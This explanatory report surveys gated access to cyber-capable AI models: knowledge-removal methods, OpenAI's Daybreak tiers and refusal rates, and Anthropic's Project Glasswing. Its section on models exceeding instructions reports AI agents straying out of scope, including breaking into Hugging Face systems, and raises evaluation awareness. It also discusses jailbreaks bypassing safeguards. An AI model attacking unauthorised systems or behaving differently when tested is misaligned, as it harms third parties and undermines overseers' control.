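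The method also worked on more realistic material. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model did nearly as well on general text as an ordinary one, and switching off a module removed about as much capability as leaving its data out of training would have. In further tests, removal became more effective as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The largest was only about three times the size of GPT-2, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in the models that companies now sell. The removal also held up better than unlearning when the researchers retrained the models on a small sample of the restricted text. They expect an attacker with more text or computing power to recover part of the capability,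 but this requires retraining the model, which a customer who can only send it questions cannot do.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that refusal training and unlearning tend to affect harmless knowledge too, because it overlaps with hazardous knowledge. They instead keep the hazardous knowledge and mark hazardous sentences with a special symbol during training. The model learns to refuse hazardous questions unless the symbol is present. Without the symbol, models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gave the hazardous answer about 18 percent of the time and kept 93 percent of their score on a general knowledge test. A developer could presumably add the symbol for verified users. But the knowledge stays in the model, so this safeguard is probably easier to break than one that removes it.

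### Deciding who qualifies

None of these methods determines who should get access. Shah and colleagues suggest that the developer first decide which uses justify access, then ask each applicant for a statement of intended use. They compare this statement to the plans scientists submit to their universities before dual-use experiments. The developer would keep checking whether the user's queries match the statement, and might inspect any data the user wants to fine-tune the model on.

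A university usually reviews a plan for one defined project, but a researcher's questions to a model can change direction within an hour. Comparing queries strictly with the statement will flag honest users, while comparing them loosely will miss attackers. Shah and colleagues do not say where to draw the line. They also write that simple jailbreaking cannot bypass a permission check, but that holds only if the system recognises that the request needs one. An attacker who disguises the subject may never trigger the check.

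Checking queries against identities also threatens privacy. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. But Clio shows overall patterns of use, which are not enough for a plan like Redwood Research's, in which staff read suspicious queries and report the people who sent them. Redwood Research accepted that privacy concerns might block monitoring on a company's main model. It suggested hiding some user details from reviewers, but mostly wanted customers to expect that their queries to powerful models aren't private.

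Requiring credentials can be unfair to researchers in countries that don't issue the certificates a developer might require. Wybitul proposes working with regional authorities and approving affected researchers by hand in the meantime. The American guidelines for companies that make DNA to order avoid relying on certificates. Shah and colleagues note that the guidelines instead recommend checking that a customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". A researcher anywhere could meet that standard, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

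Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give the decision to regulators. They divide AI systems into one tier for learning, one for research and development, and one for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use. A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest of the four ratings would decide the tier. Because the tiers apply to whole systems, they would restrict harmless uses too, a problem that demand-triggered access is meant to avoid. Toh and Jain present their model partly as equations, but use no measured values and describe their curves as illustrative. They also concede that restricting the best systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway.

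Differential access, a strategy for cybersecurity that dates from 2025, gives more weight to the people who need the capability. Its premise is that developers think mostly about attackers, and so leave defenders without useful tools. It offers developers three approaches, depending on how dangerous the capability is:

- **Promote access.** For low-risk capabilities, the developer encourages defenders to adopt the model, for example with discounts, technical help or an open release.
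- **Manage access.** For riskier capabilities, it verifies users and gives the more trusted ones fewer restrictions.
- **Deny by default.** For a capability that would let a small criminal group attack like a state, it admits only a few defenders. It may even keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks on their behalf.

The developer also considers how well a defender can use and protect the model, and how many people depend on that defender. A maker of phone software may meet both criteria, but a water utility can be vital to a city and still have weak security. Giving the utility direct access might make the model easier to steal, so the developer may do better to give access to the security companies that protect the utility.

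One managed access scheme would let independent security researchers obtain proof-of-concept exploits, code that demonstrates a flaw is real. Such code helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but criminals can build it into their own software. The default model refuses to write it. To unlock it, researchers prove their identity when they sign up, authenticate again each time they use the feature, and accept more detailed logging. The scheme could admit tens of thousands of people, so a developer might worry about legal liability if one of them misused the code. Governments could offer legal protection to developers that have suitable safeguards. The scheme also needs a classifier that can recognise these requests and withstand jailbreaks, and developing one still required further research in 2025.

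## OpenAI's verified access for cybersecurity, 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a managed access scheme much like those researchers had proposed in 2025. OpenAI's models refuse fewer requests from security workers who have verified their identity. Since August the scheme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which differ far more than their descriptions suggest.

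OpenAI had announced in December 2025 that it was preparing such a programme, and warned that its next models might reach "High" cyber capability. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. Such a model could eventually help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises, rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

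### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

The programme began with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution, since OpenAI said in its launch post that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, classifiers in the default tier looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but acknowledged that it might affect developers and security professionals.

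Those users could get past the block in three ways. An individual could verify their identity, a company could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme. Over the next nine months OpenAI released four models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it with fewer restrictions |
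| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified individuals and approved company teams |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted users in the highest of several new tiers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Users with stronger verification, for specialised work |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red users |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow |

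GPT-5.4-Cyber was the first of these models that OpenAI trained specifically to be permissive. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) mentions one new ability in particular, reverse engineering compiled software. This lets analysts examine a program without its source code, which they usually don't have for malware. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers, while expanding the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

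In May, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a broader initiative that combined its models with tools for finding and fixing flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* (2026) lists three levels of access at that point: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from the ordinary model mainly in being more permissive, but the full version of 22 June also scored somewhat higher on skill tests. TestingCatalog reported that the full version scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for security tasks, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

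The general models were also improving, so OpenAI had more to withhold from the default tier. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised access into Blue and Red.

The next general model, GPT-6 Astra, combined these tiers with a short staged release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that organisations in Daybreak would get Astra first and paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", while its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also added a more restrictive tier for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, for whom it can make Astra refuse a broader range of dual-use requests than it does for the public. Users don't apply for this tier. OpenAI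 places them in it based on how their accounts have behaved, and doesn't need to know who they are.

### What an applicant does and signs

OpenAI wants to automate as much of the verification as it can. In April the company wrote that it didn't think it was practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it preferred clear criteria, such as strong identity checks, to case-by-case judgement. Individuals therefore start with an automated identity check. To reach a higher tier, they must provide further evidence that they are legitimate defenders, and OpenAI also considers what it calls trust signals about users and their use of the models.

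OpenAI has tightened the login rules as the models have improved. *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the May expansion made a set of stricter account protections mandatory from 1 June. Since 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak has needed a hardware security key, a small physical device that the user must have to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough.

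Companies must provide more information and attest to much more. OpenAI asks for details of the organisation, a contact person, the company's existing relationship with OpenAI, and how it plans to use the access. The person submitting the form attests that the answers are accurate and that they have authority to sign for the company, and agrees to report any changes in writing. They then go through an identity check, and OpenAI confirms basic information about the business.

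The terms attached to the form cover what happens afterwards:

- The company may give access only to its own staff, and only to those with a valid need for it. It may not share or sell the access without OpenAI's written consent.
- OpenAI approves specific user accounts and API keys, and the company is responsible for everything that happens through them. It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that somebody has used them without permission.
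- OpenAI may suspend access at any time without a refund, or demand more documents.
- If someone misuses the approved accounts and a third party sues OpenAI, the company pays. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply.

Proponents of managed access suggested in 2025 that governments protect developers from this kind of liability. OpenAI instead transfers much of the financial risk to the customer by contract. This arrangement also gives an established company a strong reason to monitor its own staff, but it would do little to deter a front company with no assets.

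The contract forbids unauthorised access, credential theft, malware, denial-of-service attacks and help for sanctioned groups. It permits malware analysis, vulnerability research and planning for mock attacks, as long as nobody targets live systems without authorisation. Whether an activity is allowed therefore often depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to it, which OpenAI usually can't tell from a prompt. OpenAI has the customer's signed promise and can check for signs that the customer has broken it. It acknowledges on the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

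According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, customers need another approval to use the Red models, and the company has to set up each customer's access separately. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts connections only from a list of approved network addresses by default, according to ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber*. Someone who stole a valid API key would still have to connect from inside the customer's network or make it appear that they were doing so.

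OpenAI limits the use of its permissive models under zero data retention because it would have no stored prompts to review for attacks split into small jobs, like GTG-1002's. It has a similar concern about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may not know who the user is, what systems they are working on or why. OpenAI hasn't ruled out such access, since the company terms include provisions for customers on Amazon's cloud service. Customers can opt out of having OpenAI train models on their Daybreak data, but OpenAI can still retain their prompts for monitoring.

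In its posts of February, April and August, OpenAI describes these checks but doesn't say how many applicants it turned down, how many approved accounts it suspended, or whether any approved user misused the models. Identity checks, security keys and approved addresses make it harder to use someone else's access, and retained data help OpenAI catch people who misuse their own, but it is unknown how often either happens.

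### What Blue and Red unlock

Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, the same general model the public gets, but without the safeguards outside the model that screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders and lists malware analysis, incident response and code review among its uses. OpenAI also trained Sol itself to refuse certain requests, and Blue does not remove that training.

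Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built it by training Sol further to refuse less and to do better at specialised tasks such as developing exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack.

To measure the difference in refusals, OpenAI made an internal test of advanced requests. They involve exploit chains, ways around login checks, and privilege escalation, in which an intruder with limited access to a computer gains control over more of it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of requests that each model completed:

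| Access | Model | Requests completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue adds almost no access for this class of request. A researcher who sent 1,000 such requests would get about 15 answers without any verification, 20 through Blue and 950 through Red with the newer model. The post doesn't give the number of requests in the test, so the difference between 15 and 20 may be due to chance. The figures also show only how often the models answered, not how often they were correct.

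One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so a thief who has them may not need a password. A team staging a mock attack might use the program to show a client how much an intruder could take, but a criminal might use it to steal. GPT-5.6-Cyber was the only model that complied with the request. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the system-level safeguards.

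Blue can still be useful for other work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models across the industry. Blue would remove those refusals if they came from the outer safeguards, as when a classifier mistakes malware analysis for malware writing. The August test contains only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. A second test of the same models and tiers on ordinary tasks would have been more informative for most applicants.

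Removing the outer safeguards raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's own training accounts for nearly all of the refusals on these requests. However, the examples OpenAI published are plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The half-point difference could therefore greatly understate how much Blue helps a skilled attacker who passes verification. Jailbreaks can sometimes get past the model's training, and an attacker using Blue would not also have to get past the outer safeguards that apply on the default tier.

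Red relies much more on vetting. The model completes 95 percent of these requests, so if OpenAI admits the wrong person, the remaining protection comes mostly from monitoring and whatever specific blocks OpenAI has kept.

Red offered less of an advantage in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But Sol through Blue did better on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, perhaps because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploitation test under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Sol, the public model, was about as skilled as the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber, so in August Red mainly gave approved users permission to use abilities that Sol already had.

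OpenAI gives two examples of what that permission makes possible. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a website's code. Together, the flaws let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. In OpenAI's announcement, an executive at the security company SpecterOps said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI selected both examples, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what a typical Red customer gets from it.

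### GPT-6 Cyber and the Critical rating

OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduced a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and test exploitable flaws. OpenAI rates the new model Critical for cybersecurity, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model to reach that level. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High, one level below. OpenAI was therefore giving outside customers a model that it considers more dangerous than any earlier one in the programme, and that refuses fewer requests than the public version.

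On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1 percent. ENTER.CO reports 42.4 percent for Astra. These scores can't be compared with the 39.5 percent that TestingCatalog reported for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. OpenAI said in August that it had moved ExploitGym to a new internal version in more secure environments.

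Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in a test by an outside company, although OpenAI was involved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for Sol. This suggests much of GPT-6 Cyber's skill comes from the general model it is built on. The specialised training adds some more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

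Blue still permitted less than Red in November. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of a set of remote exploitation tasks, while Astra through Blue refused them all. OpenAI attributed the remaining 5 percent to a single task, so the set probably contained about 20 tasks. The test was small, but the result is consistent with Blue's much lower completion rate in August.

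OpenAI's researchers also tested the model on real software. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, and was still working on other fixes when it announced the results.

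The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 for each of the 948 working exploits. The figure is rough because the money also paid for patches, but it gives some idea of why OpenAI restricts the model. Many criminal groups could afford a few exploits at that price if they had access.

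Selected Red customers got the model first. ENTER.CO names Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Perplexity and Mozilla among them. OpenAI says it blocks high-risk activity even for these customers, particularly against critical infrastructure such as power plants and water systems. Dragos, an industrial security company, had tested the protections in a mock power plant, giving the model very little instruction. The model distinguished the industrial equipment from ordinary office computers and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for the plant's protective relays, which shut off equipment when something goes wrong. OpenAI refined the safeguards after the exercise.

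### When the model exceeds its instructions

The application requirements and contract are all meant to establish that the user is trustworthy. But GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber often work as agents, which take many actions on their own after a person sets a task. A verified user can ask for a lawful test of one computer, and the agent may attack a different one.

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test left their task and broke into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but other models in the 5.6 series were. Verifying users' identities could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

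OpenAI has described another case, from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI asked agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden item. It told them which networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 19 identified events, agents acted outside the simulated range. Two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Few users would be more trustworthy than AISI, and it had good reason to turn the safeguards off.

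An agent that exceeds its limits can do harm even when no user is malicious, and misuse exposure omits this risk because it counts only malicious users. The expected harm depends on how many tasks honest users run, how often the agent exceeds its limits and what it does there. Verification affects this harm mainly by limiting the number of users. Tiered access can even increase it, because the safeguards that OpenAI removes for approved users might also have stopped a straying agent. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model pursues something other than what its user or developer wants.

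OpenAI tried to reduce the problem through training. Its ExploitGym Honeypot test, based on the Hugging Face attack, gives a model a task and an opportunity to exploit a service outside the authorised scope. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93 percent of tests, compared with 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions that OpenAI recommends for real use, GPT-6 Cyber did so in every test.

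This is a large improvement, but agents perform many tasks. If a security company ran 1,000 independent tasks that each offered the same temptation, with no safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber would have about an even chance of committing at least one violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber would reach the same odds after 12 tasks. The actual rate could be much lower, because most real jobs probably contain fewer temptations than a test designed around them, and customers can add the safety instructions.

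It could also be higher in situations that the test doesn't resemble. OpenAI's training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation that mimicked the Hugging Face attack, and the honeypot test drew on the same incident. The model may have learned to avoid that mistake better than it learned to respect limits in general. Fouad Matin, who is responsible for cyber preparedness at OpenAI, also told reporters that evaluation awareness remained a concern. A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave better in the test than in real use.

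Other controls don't depend on the model's training. OpenAI advises customers to run security work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to important systems or the open internet, and to specify which systems and actions an agent may use. In Codex, customers can switch on auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run and can block those that look destructive. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged customers to use auto-review but did not require it. These controls gave customers considerable protection against a straying agent, but a customer could pass the identity check without using them.

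A newer product, Daybreak Red Team, leaves customers with less to configure. *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (Help Net Security, 13 November 2026) describes agents that look for ways to attack a customer's web application, confirm which flaws are real, and later test whether a patch works. The agents operate in isolated environments, and a review system controls which applications they can reach. Red Team resembles the proposal that a developer run simulated attacks on defenders' behalf, because customers get the findings they need while the agents' access stays limited. A companion product, Defense Factory, investigates flaws and drafts patches for engineers to check.

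### Defenders and open-weight models

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can download an open-weight model, remove its guardrails and ask it for anything, while researchers verified by OpenAI still get refusals. The Vanguard USA relayed this complaint from TechCrunch's coverage of GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI's own figures support part of the complaint. A Blue user who needs a working exploit, for example to prove to a software maker that a flaw is serious, will almost always get a refusal. But researchers can download the same open-weight models that attackers use, so Blue doesn't leave them with worse tools than before. A stronger version of the complaint is that OpenAI has a better model but won't let verified defenders use it for this work, which denies them an advantage over attackers. How much they lose depends on how far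 the open models trail OpenAI's and how long it takes to get into Red.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the complaint directly, but its earlier posts partly address it. In February it predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its best tools to defenders first. In August it presented GPT-5.6-Cyber partly as a response to researchers whose requests GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing, and told teams that develop exploits to apply for Red. It plans to give every Red customer GPT-6 Cyber. For defenders short of money, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

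Some evidence suggests that access helps public defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. Attackers were already targeting these devices, and CERT Polska confirmed that MikroTik's fixes prevented the attacks it had observed. But a national agency is among the easiest applicants to verify. The complaint matters most for independent researchers, who may have the same skills but no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI has not published how many of these researchers apply for Red or how many it accepts.

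## Project Glasswing: a model given only to invited organisations

Independent researchers can apply to OpenAI's programme, but for Project Glasswing, Anthropic mostly chose the users itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

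OpenAI had also given outside partners early access to GPT-2 in 2019, but those partners mainly studied the model's risks. Anthropic wanted its partners to reduce the risk by fixing flaws that a similar model might help an attacker find.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claims that AI models could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so removing that ability would probably have made the model worse at ordinary programming too. The company planned instead to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous answers, and to try them first on a less capable Opus model.

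As evidence of the danger, Anthropic said it had used the model for a few weeks and found thousands of zero-day flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples that developers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

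These finds are impressive, but Anthropic picked them from thousands, so they are weak evidence about the typical find. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. This can prove that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

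### Partners, permitted work and money

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their code, test compiled programs without the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and run mock attacks on their systems. The other organisations could scan their own software and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access through a separate programme.

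Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Beyond those credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Participants can use the credits to have a model find flaws and write patches, but the credits can't pay volunteers to read the reports.

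### Unauthorised access in April

A small group of outsiders reportedly got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group talked on a private Discord channel and got in through a contractor's environment after guessing the model's web address. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group based its guess on information from an earlier leak. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

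Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. In June it stated that new organisations would have to meet its security requirements before they got the model, but it didn't link this to the incident.

If the reports are accurate, the group got in through a contractor, not through a flaw in the invitation list. Every organisation that handles the model adds staff and contractors whom Anthropic hasn't chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a year is then about 40 percent with 50 organisations and about 87 percent with 200.

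### From 50 organisations to security products

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in industries the first group barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) names Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the new members.

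Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The 2025 proposals for differential access would also have favoured defenders on whom many people depend. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of those who would need access.

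In August Anthropic, which had by then replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, tried to reach more defenders without giving them the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can prompt a model freely, and that the risk is much lower if the user can only receive a particular kind of output, such as a patch. Business customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, a tool that lists flaws and suggests a fix for each. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic was also working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products, where a customer might receive a list of patches but could not request an exploit.

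This is a sensible way to widen access, but a detailed report of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker. The safety of the scans therefore depends partly on whether customers own the code they submit. Ownership would be especially hard to check for open-source code, because anyone can copy it into their own account.

Anthropic also announced the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In October it merged Glasswing into its application-based Cyber Verification Program.

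### What the model found

According to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) and published on 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind popular websites, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 using Claude Opus 4.6.

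Anthropic published much larger totals in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, a Reuters report, says partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, were rated high or critical.

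The 129,000 comes from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean at least about 645,000 flaws. That could be too high if partners who had found a lot were more likely to answer the survey. The counts may also be inconsistent, because companies can define vulnerabilities and rate their severity differently. A flaw in an internal tool that few people can reach may count the same as one in a public web server. The total is good evidence that partners found the model useful, but it's a poor measure of how much danger they removed.

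It also doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* says that partners found the 129,000 in their own systems, which they could usually repair themselves. Mozilla's 271 fixes and a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches suggest that some partners fixed flaws quickly. No comparable figure exists for the partners as a whole.

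### Why patching fell behind

Far more is known about the open-source scans, because Anthropic (2026) tracks them on a public dashboard. These are its totals for 2 November 2026, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
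| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without the same review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in total, and maintainers had patched about one in eight. A patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many do.

The first delay comes before maintainers learn of a possible flaw. Anthropic employs six outside firms to reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report, and by November they had reviewed only 17 percent of the findings. Some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic says many others remained unreported because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

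The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to understand the flaw, write a fix and release it. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons why so few had been patched. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before Anthropic publishes the details. Some had probably released fixes without announcing them. Maintainers also had too many reports to deal with, including many poor ones that other people had generated with AI. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

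Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster mainly because they were repairing their own software and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

Open-source patching sped up. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited the dashboard in June, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, reports had roughly tripled and patches had grown more than sixfold. That is still only about 27 patches a week. At that rate, maintainers would need just over three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic stopped looking for new ones. The estimate is rough because some reports will be wrong or not worth fixing,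 and some fixes go unrecorded.

Delay matters more as exploits become cheaper. According to the Atlantic Council article, Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. An attacker with a similar model could do the same after a patch comes out but before most users install it. Fortune, covering the unauthorised access in April, warned that AI could now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders might be left exposed.

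Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 the company will publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-day flaws, will also move to 30 days in 2028. Anthropic acknowledges that the change could put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will include a patch or another way to reduce the danger where it can. For serious flaws already past the old deadline, it is giving maintainers another 30 days.

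### The disputed counts

Some critics think the official numbers are too generous. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, where Anthropic posts hashes and later reveals the details. It found that the ledger had gained just 15 fixes since September, while the models had produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

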